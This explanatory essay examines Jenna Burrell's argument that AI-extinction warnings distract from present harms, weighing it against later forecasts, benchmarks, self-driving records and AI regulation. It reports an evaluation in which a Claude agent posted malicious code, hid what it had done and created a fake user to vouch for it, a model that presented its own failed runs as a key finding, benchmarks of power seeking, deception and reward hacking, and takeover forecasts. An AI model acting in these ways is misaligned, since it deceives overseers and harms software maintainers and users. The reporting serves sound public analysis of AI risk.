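# Jenna Burrell's argument that warnings of AI extinction distract from present harms

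## Who is Jenna Burrell, and what was she responding to?

Jenna Burrell is a sociologist of technology. In June 2023 she published a short essay about the warnings, common that spring, that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. The heads of several leading AI companies had signed one of those warnings. Burrell argued that such talk draws attention away from the harm AI already does and the power those companies are gaining. Her argument is one version of the distraction claim, the idea that attention to AI extinction reduces attention to present harms. Other critics made similar arguments, often in harsher words, and it is easy to attribute their statements to her. Her own work on the subject consists of that essay, some earlier commentary on chatbots, a journal issue she co-edited and a long interview.

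According to her Data & Society profile, Burrell has a bachelor's degree in computer science from Cornell and a doctorate in sociology from the London School of Economics, and she wrote a book about young people in the internet cafés of urban Ghana. She became a professor at UC Berkeley's School of Information, where she co-directed the Algorithmic Fairness and Opacity Group. Its faculty and students, drawn from across the campus, studied how to design, use or regulate algorithmic systems so that they support a more just society. She then became director of research at Data & Society, a nonprofit research institute. She is now an affiliate there and a visiting researcher at the University of Tokyo. Her current interests include ways of protecting human control and autonomy as AI spreads, and many people who worry about extinction would describe their own work similarly.

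### The terms, and the two communities

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would qualify, even if it killed nobody. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks.

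In a common version of the extinction argument, a company builds AGI, the AGI speeds up research on its own successors, and the successors become superintelligent. If they then pursue goals that conflict with human survival, people may be unable to stop them. Critics dispute every step. Someone can also reject the whole argument and still fear an AI catastrophe, for instance because a malicious person might use a much weaker system to help design a pathogen.

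AI safety is the research community mainly concerned with keeping advanced AI from causing catastrophe. Its members try to train models to pursue the goals their makers intended, test them for dangerous abilities and study how they work internally. Many of these researchers have access to the most capable systems because they work at the companies that build them, which also gives outsiders a reason to be suspicious.

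AI ethics is the research community mainly concerned with present harms, fairness and accountability. Present harms are damage that AI systems and their makers do now, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and exploited labor. AI ethics researchers study systems already in use, in hiring or policing for example, and ask who is responsible when those systems make mistakes. Burrell's work at Berkeley is part of this field. This community and the one concerned with AI extinction overlap more than their disputes suggest, because a chatbot that misleads its users is a problem for both, and some people work in both.

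### The two letters of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, usually known as the pause letter. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably. They cited OpenAI's earlier statement that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast their computing power grew, and said that point had come.

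The demand was narrower than "pause" may suggest. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says the organisers wanted neither a halt to all AI research nor a ban on products already on the market.

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Fortune (2023) covered its launch. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the chief executives of two AI firms, Stability AI and Conjecture. Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that Altman, who runs OpenAI, complained that the earlier letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". According to Meyer, critics more commonly objected that it drew attention to possible long-term dangers and away from demonstrable ones such as propaganda and bias. Six months passed without the moratorium it had called for.

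The second text, the extinction statement, came out on May 30, 2023. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, organised it. In a single sentence, the signatories said that the world should treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 initial signatories. This time, they included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

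The statement doesn't call for a pause, a law or any other specific measure, and its brevity was deliberate. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Meyer's magazine that a longer text can bury its main message and that "people might object to small details." He hoped the sentence would prompt others to think about policy. A short preamble to the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* gives its purpose as helping people voice concern about the most severe risks and showing how many experts shared that concern.

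The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it "crucial" to address the harm that people around the world already feel from AI, and in it Hendrycks named misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks. So the organisers did not ask anyone to drop present harms, which matters a good deal for the distraction claim. But the one sentence that the signatories endorsed, and that newspapers could print whole, does not mention those harms.

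Much of the early reaction was hostile. Goudarzi asked why companies that feared their own technology so much kept improving and releasing it. Meyer thought the statement would probably feed a moral panic. The linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington wrote that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract everyone from their own practices, including data theft and heavy energy use. Bender was accusing them of a motive, which the distraction claim doesn't require, because attention can drift from one subject to another without anyone intending it. Burrell's essay followed in June.

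### What Burrell had already written about chatbots

Burrell began disputing public claims about AI before either letter appeared. In February 2023, in response to the discussion of ChatGPT, she argued that fears of machines replacing people were overblown.

Burrell's fullest statement is an opinion piece she wrote for Poynter, a nonprofit institute that supports journalism, dated February 9, 2023. She begins by observing that a Google image search for "artificial intelligence" returns brains, robots and humanoid figures. She called this anthropomorphism, the habit of giving human qualities to nonhuman things, and argued that it keeps people from understanding how the tools work and how they affect us.

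Burrell argues that picturing AI as humanlike hides the human labor behind it. People wrote the text that the models learn from, and others around the world are on call to correct errors, moderate content, step in when a tool gets stuck and even guide robots along city streets. The picture also hides a fairly simple mechanism. ChatGPT produces likely sequences of words using patterns in an enormous body of text, which was available because so much of daily life had moved online. She wrote that readers should think of autocomplete, not Shakespeare. She would have preferred the terms "data mining" or "statistical optimization" to "learning" and "intelligence", because they at least do not mislead.

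Burrell also predicted that ChatGPT "is unlikely to ever come close to human capabilities", because the design of such tools lacks common sense and symbolic reasoning (the ability to work with explicit rules and concepts). Her point about hidden labor would hold even if this forecast were wrong, since a system could do everything a person can and still depend on the unpaid writing of millions and the badly paid work of thousands. She presented the two together as one correction to the hype, though later events can test only the forecast.

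She also blamed journalists for misleading headlines. One of her examples was from the magazine Salon, "AI chatbots can write, but can't think." She thought that even "write" gave the software too much credit. *Demystify ChatGPT*, a Stanford student paper by Ji, repeats the example and puts Burrell's name in brackets directly after the headline, so a reader could easily think she wrote the Salon article. Salon credits the article to Jeffrey Lee Funk and Gary N. Smith, and Ji's citation is to the Poynter piece, in which Burrell criticizes the headline.

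Ji adds a step that Burrell's February piece lacks: humanlike language feeds fear of catastrophe, and this fear obscures present harms. Ji's evidence for this is weak. Ji sorted about 10,000 tweets by computer and found humanlike language in 15% of those from the time of AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, and in 25% of those from the time of ChatGPT. About 30% of the ChatGPT tweets framed AI as a threat. But the sorting relied on word lists, and a tweet whose author felt "uncomfortable" about ChatGPT giving sermons counted as a threat. The figures also cannot show that the humanlike language caused the fear.

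Burrell did see uses for ChatGPT. In a webinar for journalists, which Cemaj Hochstein wrote up in *The Benefits and Pitfalls of ChatGPT for Journalists* (2023) a few days before the Poynter piece, she recommended it for simplifying academic papers, drafting interview questions and giving an article a last edit. In the Poynter piece, she denied that it could copyedit even adequately. These views are consistent only if the journalist checks every change, which she did insist on. Her main warning in the webinar was that the chatbot makes things up where it lacks data. When she asked it for experts in data science, it listed well-known academics. When she asked for Ghanaian experts, none of the names she checked belonged to a real person. This is a good test, and her years of research on Ghana probably helped her think of it.

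By the end of the month, her argument was close to the one she would make in June. Chua (2023) interviewed her by text message for the news site Semafor, in *Data & Society's Jenna Burrell thinks we're worrying about the wrong things*, and asked what the media were getting wrong. Burrell answered that the conversation had become "too caught up in the fear of automation, of people being replaced." Asked what people should fear, she talked about money. She thought that writers whose work trains the models ought to get paid and that copyright law needed to adapt. She also asked who was getting extremely rich, and called the consolidation of power "a bit terrifying."

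The February argument already contrasted a prominent fear with a neglected question about wealth and power, as the later argument would. But the fear in February was about job loss, which could just as easily be listed as a present harm. Whether people worry too much about being replaced also depends on what the machines turn out to be able to do.

### Replacement, three years on

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is one attempt to measure that. It was produced by the data company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, the same nonprofit that organised the extinction statement. It gathers 240 freelance projects, most of them from professionals on the online marketplace Upwork, in fields including game development, product design, architecture and data analysis. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job and the finished work a professional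 produced. The median project took that person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

An AI agent, a model that can use software and work through many steps, receives the brief and files and must deliver a finished product. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good as the human's, with no partial credit for nearly finished projects.

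In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, which was consistent with what Burrell had written almost three years earlier. About eight months later, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a score of 16.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private for scoring, so the number of acceptable projects rose from roughly six to roughly 95 in thirteen months.

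That is hard to reconcile with "unlikely to ever come close." A defender of Burrell could reply, with some justification, that she was describing the ChatGPT of early 2023, and that agents which use tools and work through long problems are a different kind of system. But her forecast also covered "similar tools," and the new agents are still built around language models.

The index is less informative about whole jobs because Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that require dealing with other people, and anything whose results take time to show. It would not include tasks like interviewing a reluctant source, which Burrell's audience of journalists does for a living.

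Models also fell short in tests on one employer's ordinary tasks. The research group Epoch AI gave them work its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models met 65% of the standards Epoch applies to employees, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. One model set too low a text limit for the systems it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then reported those failures as a key finding. Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newest, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none reached the employee standard. The choice of tasks somewhat disadvantages the models, because Epoch had earlier dropped a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do and that Epoch now partly automates.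 For the other tasks, Hong and colleagues still want a person to check the output and fix the mistakes, as Burrell told journalists to do in February 2023.

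## What does her June 2023 essay say about predictions?

The online publication Tech Policy Press ran Burrell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* (2023) on June 6, a week after the extinction statement came out. The essay is six paragraphs long and moves quickly. Set out in steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who build technology fix their attention on a future that is always just around the corner. This distracts everyone from the present and excuses the builders from responsibility for it.
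2. AI already does harm, for example through racial bias in facial recognition, violations of privacy and the exploitation of labor. These problems have no easy solutions, and certainly none that put profit first.
3. The extinction statement turns people's eyes to the future again, and its tone of emergency drowns out other conversations about AI.
4. The threat is useful to people with money in AI, because it creates urgency and nobody can disprove it.
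5. Prominent technologists have made confident predictions that failed, so the public should reconsider how far to trust them.
6. Powerful figures in the industry stand to gain enormous wealth and power from AI.
7. Therefore, their warnings distract people from present harms and from that power. People should work on today's problems, and the future belongs to all of them.

Burrell gives the exploitation of labor a single clause, which is surprising given how much she had written about hidden workers in February. She also hedges about motives, calling it "perhaps not a coincidence" that Altman signed while he was objecting to European regulation.

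Burrell calls the threat of extinction "imagined" and "speculative", but she never argues that it is impossible or estimates how likely it is. This leaves a gap in her argument, because a warning can be convenient for Altman and also true. Someone who thought AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone would still worry after learning that the warning suited OpenAI. To persuade that reader to focus on present harms, Burrell needs the risk to be small or remote, and only her remarks about predictions support that. She could defend a weaker conclusion, that company executives shouldn't decide what everyone else talks about, which would hold even if the risk were large.

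### The proximate future

Burrell takes the idea of the proximate future from Paul Dourish, a computer scientist, and Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist who worked in the technology industry. They were studying ubiquitous computing, a research field that aims to build small computers and sensors into ordinary surroundings. Mark Weiser set out the field's vision in a 1991 article. Dourish and Bell noticed that more than a decade later, researchers were still describing much the same future as about to arrive. They found that 47% of 108 papers from the field's main conference between 2001 and 2004 were oriented toward this kind of future.

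They thought the habit was harmful because it made current technology look irrelevant or already out of date, and because it let researchers treat social problems as details that someone else would clean up later.

Dourish and Bell offered two explanations for why the future had not come. Either it never could, because people kept moving it ahead of them, or it had already come in a form nobody had planned. Their example of the second was Singapore, where almost everyone carried a mobile phone and drivers paid tolls electronically, but people didn't think of this as especially futuristic. Burrell's title, with its "ever-receding horizon", reflects the first explanation. Her second paragraph is closer to the other, since she owns a wifi-connected washing machine and a smart speaker but still has chores.

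The concept describes how people talk about a technology and can't be used to predict whether the technology will arrive. Dourish and Bell make a similar point about their word "myth" in *Divining a Digital Future*, which Burrell cites. They use it for the stories that drive a field, without implying that the stories are false.

It's also unclear how well a pattern found in optimistic promises applies to warnings, though part of it does. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) groups people who expect AGI to be a blessing with those who expect a curse as "transformationalists", because both largely assume that AI could soon transform society. If technologists habitually overestimate how soon that will happen, the warnings are wrong about the timing too.

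This excuse works less well for warnings of extinction. A researcher who promises effortless living can tell people to put up with today's faults because progress will remove them. Someone who warns of extinction is saying that progress will make things worse, and it is hard to see how that helps them avoid responsibility. Burrell would presumably reply that it can still help a company avoid responsibility for present harms, if people blame the future danger on a machine.

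Weiser's future stayed about the same distance away for years, whereas the future described in some prominent warnings about AI has moved closer. Hinton concedes in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) that superintelligence is nearer than he had ever believed, though this doesn't prove that it is near.

### Can anyone disprove the warning?

Burrell calls the threat "ultimately unfalsifiable", meaning that no evidence could show it to be false, because "something not-quite-yet realized cannot be disproven." Her point is correct as a criticism of the one-sentence extinction statement, which gives neither a date nor a probability. If humanity were doing well in 2100, the signatories could still say that the danger lay ahead. Taken literally, though, her reason is too broad, because it would also apply to weather forecasts, which can be checked once the forecast date arrives.

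The fact that the sentence can't be disproved is a weaker reason for ignoring it. In 2018 nobody could have disproved an undated warning of a severe pandemic, but preparing for one would still have been sensible. The comparison is imperfect because people had lived through pandemics and could estimate how often they occur, while there are no past extinctions caused by AI from which to make a similar estimate.

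Other people have since attached dates to their predictions. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, opened a lecture in Toronto on November 9, 2026 by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth, and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, and he put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible.

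A week later he gave shorter-term numbers on a podcast. He had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, unless the industry slows down.

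These forecasts can be tested, but only weakly. Suppose a reader finds Christiano's 50% estimate of the three-year takeover risk and a skeptic's 1% estimate equally believable. If AI development continues at full speed and there is no takeover by November 2029, Christiano will have given that outcome a 50% chance and the skeptic 99%. The reader should then give Christiano's estimate a weight of 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.99), or about a third, and the skeptic's about two thirds. That is a real shift, but far from a refutation. For the one-year forecasts of 10% and 1%, an uneventful year would move the reader only from an even split to about 48% for Christiano and 52% for the skeptic.

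Forecasters normally get around this by making many predictions, so that others can check whether their 10% events happen about a tenth of the time, but nobody can check a takeover forecast that way. The coin-flip forecast is also conditional on the speed of AI development, so if governments slow development down, the forecast no longer applies and nobody can mark it wrong. Burrell's objection therefore still has some force against dated warnings, but "unfalsifiable" is too strong a word for them.

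### What researchers can measure now

The argument for catastrophe also depends on claims about how AI systems behave, and researchers can test some of those claims without waiting for a disaster. In Toronto, Christiano described a recent safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, which Field also reports. A Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the code's maintainers obstructed it, the agent hid what it had done and created a fake user to vouch for the request. This was a single incident, so it can't show how common such behavior is.

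Benchmarks give a more systematic picture. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, selected ten kinds of bad behavior that public tests already measure. Some of them appear in arguments about losing control of AI:

- power seeking, where a model takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need
- deception, where it states something it "privately knows to be false"
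- reward hacking, where it exploits a stand-in for the goal and neglects what the user wants

The list also includes social bias and privacy violation, which roughly match two of Burrell's three examples of present harm, though she was writing about facial recognition and data collection and these tests cover text. The other five are sycophancy, hallucination, concealing uncertainty, complying with jailbreaks, and following instructions hidden in data. Her third example, labor exploitation, is understandably absent, since no test of a model's answers can detect how a company treats its workers.

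Chen and colleagues then had AI agents look for training methods that reduce each failure in small open models. They scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed, so a model that rose from 40% to 70% on a test would have closed half the gap. The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers' ideas closed 20%, although the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

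If a model deceives people less after half an hour of training, that is modest evidence against the more pessimistic claims, just as resistance to every method would have been evidence for them. But the tests can't show whether a takeover is coming. Chen and colleagues call their benchmarks proxies for real use, and they point out that no benchmark exists for a failure nobody has noticed yet.

Denials of the risk are not much easier to check. Logically, "AI will never wipe out humanity" is easier to falsify than "AI will wipe out humanity some day", because a single event would refute it, but that event is extinction, and nobody would be left to record it. An uneventful year doesn't refute the more cautious claim that the risk is tiny, but it doesn't show that the claim is right either, just as one safe trip home doesn't show that drunk driving is safe. Denials about what AI can do are easier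 to check. People could check Burrell's own February 2023 forecast about ChatGPT, for instance, and it has held up poorly.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Burrell invites readers to compare old predictions with what happened. Her first example is Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible and who signed the extinction statement. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton called it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or ten at most. He compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down.

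Even the longer deadline has now passed. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. In May 2026, 7,469 job advertisements for radiologists were open, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Burrell wrote in 2023 that AI had come "nowhere near addressing" a major shortage of radiologists, and that shortage continues.

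Hinton has partly retracted his prediction that AI would replace radiologists. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. That explanation is a bit generous to himself, since in 2016 he compared radiologists to a coyote that had already gone over a cliff but hadn't looked down. Still, the economist Joshua Gans, who was there when Hinton said it, also thinks people should separate Hinton's prediction from his advice.

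The advice was clearly bad, because the shortage would now be worse if hospitals had followed it. Hinton's mistake was to assume that software that could do one task, reading scans, could replace radiologists altogether. The employment figures are a poor test of his narrower prediction about images, though, because radiologists could keep their jobs even if software read every scan better than they do. The public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Radiologists also advise other doctors, and some perform procedures. Cheaper and faster imaging has increased demand for scans as well, and caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

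### Musk, Tesla and Waymo

Burrell's other example is Elon Musk, who had said that self-driving cars would imminently surpass and replace human drivers. She contrasts this with Tesla files leaked by a whistleblower, which showed that safety problems were still widespread. She doesn't quote or date Musk's claim. Her point about Tesla holds up reasonably well, because self-driving cars have not replaced human drivers, and in July 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described Tesla as still testing driverless vehicles.

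Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has a very different record. By its own analysis, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. That is 82% fewer than the 3.77 per million miles it estimates for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas.

A company's report on its own safety deserves some suspicion, but an outside study found similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, examined about 50 million earlier miles. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The second figure varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The Inquirer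 adds that driverless cars often travel empty, which lowers the injury rate because fewer people are aboard to get hurt.

Both comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo ran into trouble. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the order followed repeated incidents in construction zones and that Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country. Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). City rides continued. Waymo's cars therefore appear to be much safer than human drivers on city streets, but regulators do not yet trust them on freeways.

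None of this supports Musk's claims about Tesla. IIHS notes that companies other than Waymo do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. But if a reader in 2023 had concluded from Tesla's problems that cars would not soon drive more safely than people, Waymo would have proved that reader wrong on city streets within about three years.

### How much should old mistakes count?

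Burrell asks the public to "reassess the authority and trustworthiness" of people whose predictions failed. This is a fair response to the extinction statement in particular, because it is a single sentence without an argument, and readers who find it persuasive do so mainly because of who signed it. Hinton, one of the most impressive signatories, was certain about radiologists and was wrong, so people should trust him less the next time he sounds certain about timing.

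These failed predictions justify only a limited discount on warnings about AI. Burrell chose two that she already knew had gone badly, and a fair assessment of Hinton or Musk would need all their forecasts, including the successful ones. Hinton said in Toronto that he had also erred in the other direction, by expecting superintelligence to take longer. His mistake about radiologists cannot count against Christiano, who has his own record and reasons.

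It also matters why a forecast failed. Radiologists kept their work partly because of payment rules and partly because patients need more from them than a reading of a scan. Payment rules would not stop an AI that was trying to seize power, so some of what protected radiologists would not protect people from a takeover. But people who fear a takeover often reason from what AI can do in tests to what it could do in the world, which is uncomfortably similar to how Hinton reasoned from reading scans to replacing doctors. Evidence about how well AI agents handle long, messy projects is therefore more useful than further study of the 2016 video.

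A delay also discredits a warning less than it does a promise. People who prepared for a disaster ten years too early might still be glad they did, while investors who backed driverless cars that early may have lost their money.

Technical knowledge may settle less of this dispute than either side would like. Fisher and Severini argue that believers and skeptics disagree mostly about how history and technological change work, so we need a broader idea of who counts as an expert. They cite Hinton, who has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists about AI to temperament and said he worries about extinction because he is "mildly depressed".

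## What does she say about companies and power, and what does she want instead?

Burrell ends her June 2023 essay with a scene from *The Wizard of Oz*. Dorothy and her friends tremble before an enormous talking head until they notice a man working the controls behind a curtain. He tells them to pay no attention to him. She thinks technology executives who warn of extinction similarly attribute power to the machine, so people fear the software and don't ask who owns it or who will get rich from it.

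The image of the wizard suggests deliberate deception, because he knows what he is doing. Elsewhere in the essay she claims only that a dark future has "some strategic value" for people with money in AI. That could be true even if every executive who signed the extinction statement meant it.

Fear of AI doesn't always distract from the people building it. When Altman spoke at University College London in May 2023, protesters gathered outside with a sign about a "suicide AGI race". *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes one of them, Gideon Futerman, a student of existential risk. In a criticism Burrell could have made herself, he said that people shouldn't let Silicon Valley multimillionaires "with a messiah complex" decide what everyone wants.

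### Altman and the European rules

Burrell's main example is Altman, who signed the extinction statement while the EU was preparing a major AI law. He had recently suggested that the law might drive OpenAI out of Europe. Burrell said the law dealt with present concerns, such as copyright, privacy and police use of AI, which she thought the industry found much harder to confront than a speculative future.

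Altman did make the threat, though with conditions. Perrigo quotes him on May 24 as saying, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating". He called the law "not inherently flawed" and said OpenAI would try to comply. He objected to the draft's "high risk" category, which might have included ChatGPT and GPT-4 and brought extra safety requirements. Two days later he wrote that the company had "no plans to leave", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). Burrell's essay doesn't mention that he withdrew the threat four days before the extinction statement came out.

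Better evidence for her argument came out two weeks after the essay, when TIME reported on records of OpenAI's dealings with EU officials that it had obtained through freedom of information requests. In September 2022, OpenAI had sent the officials a seven-page paper in which it argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The company also opposed an amendment that would have classified AI systems as high-risk if their text or images could pass for human work.

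The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 lacked that amendment and earlier wording that suggested general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. It also gave the makers of those systems a shorter list of duties. OpenAI may not have been solely responsible, since Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes. Although Altman spent that spring publicly calling for AI regulation, his company had already worked to weaken the most comprehensive AI law anyone had drafted.

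The records don't connect the lobbying to the extinction warning. OpenAI sent its paper eight months before the statement came out, and in the passages TIME describes, the company cited its existing safeguards and did not mention a future catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, and Burrell offers no evidence that OpenAI influenced its timing.

The final EU AI Act also fits rather poorly with her contrast between present and speculative concerns. Since August 2, 2025, *Article 55* has required makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them and reduce that risk. Systemic risk includes large-scale harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

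Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, lists four risks that the code requires them always to assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The law that Burrell used as an example of present-day concerns now has a code that deals with one of the main fears about the future.

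The list of signatories still gives Burrell's argument some support. The European Commission reports that xAI, Musk's company, signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, and not the ones on transparency and copyright. This is roughly what she would expect from a company whose founder signed the pause letter. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code.

### The other people who signed

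The "powerful tech figures" Burrell wrote about were a minority of the people who signed the extinction statement. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, say that more than 100 AI professors signed it and that most signatories were academics who did not work in industry. Both had signed the statement and helped write it and collect signatures, so they were defending their own project.

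If they are right, it is hard to argue that the whole statement was an industry ploy. Burrell can still ask why the executives signed it, and their names did attract attention. The headline on Meyer's report, for instance, was about Altman.

Suppose, though, that Altman had a selfish motive and would have signed whether or not he thought the danger was real. His signature would then not be evidence for or against the danger. The signature of a professor with no stake in an AI company would count as much as before, and so would any argument for the risk. It also isn't obvious whether a company benefits from warning of extinction, because the warning advertises the power of its product but may also frighten customers and invite regulation.

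### The executives in 2026

By late 2026 some of the same executives were asking for binding rules. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. In November Amodei outlined a law for the leading AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

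David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry gets regulators to serve its interests at the public's expense.

Someone who shares Burrell's suspicions will have several objections to the plan. An executive is again both describing the emergency and proposing the remedy. A rich company can afford audits more easily than a new rival can, and if every company has to wait, the leading ones stay ahead. None of the measures would help someone misidentified by facial recognition software.

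Supporters of the plan can answer that a company trying to escape regulation would hardly propose giving the government the power to stop its training runs. This is a good answer to the simplest argument about motive, that executives talk about extinction to keep regulators away. It is a weaker answer to Sacks, because companies can also gain from rules that suit them.

The events of 2023 are also a reason for caution. In May of that year, Altman asked the US Congress to create an agency to license the most powerful AI systems, only months after OpenAI had tried to loosen the European draft. It will be easier to judge the executives' sincerity if legislators draft a bill along Amodei's lines and outsiders can see which clauses the companies try to remove.

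Sacks uses his charge to argue against Amodei's rules, whereas Burrell thinks governments should regulate AI. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Burrell and three other researchers. Burrell compared AI to cars, which governments license and hold to safety standards. She also rejected the idea that people must choose between accepting all technology and having none.

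### A journal issue about power

The interview was about *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday that Burrell edited with Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society. The issue came out in April 2024, and only part of it deals with AGI or AI safety. dblp's *First Monday, Volume 29* also lists papers on undersea cables in Africa and on automated content moderation.

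Burrell told Hendrix that the project began after a conference rejected one of her papers, though with useful reviews. She knew of other work on AI and power that was "not really finding a home", so she asked around for similar papers, and the contributors then reviewed one another's work. Metcalf added that earlier reviewers had often told the authors, more or less, not to name power, or had complained that a paper was too negative about the computing community or generalized too much.

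In *Introduction for the special issue*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) wrote that the power, wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" appear to limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. On this view, controlling what people say about the industry is itself a form of power. In her June essay, Burrell had accused executives of steering the public conversation, and here she and Metcalf extended the complaint to research.

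Their evidence from rejected papers is thin. Conferences turn down a lot of work, and the editors went looking for papers about power that had struggled, so they could not tell whether such papers fail more often than others. Some of the reviewers may also have been right about the generalizing. Work that names power does get published in the field. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, in which Maas argues that some seemingly innocent AI systems dominate citizens. Burrell and Metcalf could reply that this paper appeared at an ethics conference, outside the mainstream of the field.

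Burrell could also use their argument to answer Brauner and Chan, because academics who don't work for AI companies might still be influenced by the industry. But if she took it that far, almost no signature could count as independent, and it is hard to see what evidence would count against her.

The issue also contains a paper by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, on what they call the TESCREAL bundle, which comprises transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four related movements. They argue that these ideologies, which promise a utopia through AGI, motivate the race to build it. One objection is that the label implies a shared program. Torres concedes that many people at the AI companies reject these ideas or have never noticed the connection.

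Burrell did not write that paper, and she drew a modest lesson from it, telling Hendrix that engineers should go back to solving specific problems. Her colleagues went further in the same conversation. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, spoke of its "manufactured urgency", Metcalf called the TESCREAL vision anti-human, and Torres called it a kind of tyranny.

### How a fair algorithm can dominate

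Burrell's own contribution is *Automated decision-making as domination*. She told Hendrix that she had started it years earlier, when everyone seemed to be discussing algorithmic fairness. They usually meant dividing money or opportunity so that each person got a fair share. She was more alarmed that software was replacing human self-determination, and wanted to ask when that is acceptable and what people give up. She turned to philosophers who had criticized fairness as a measure of justice.

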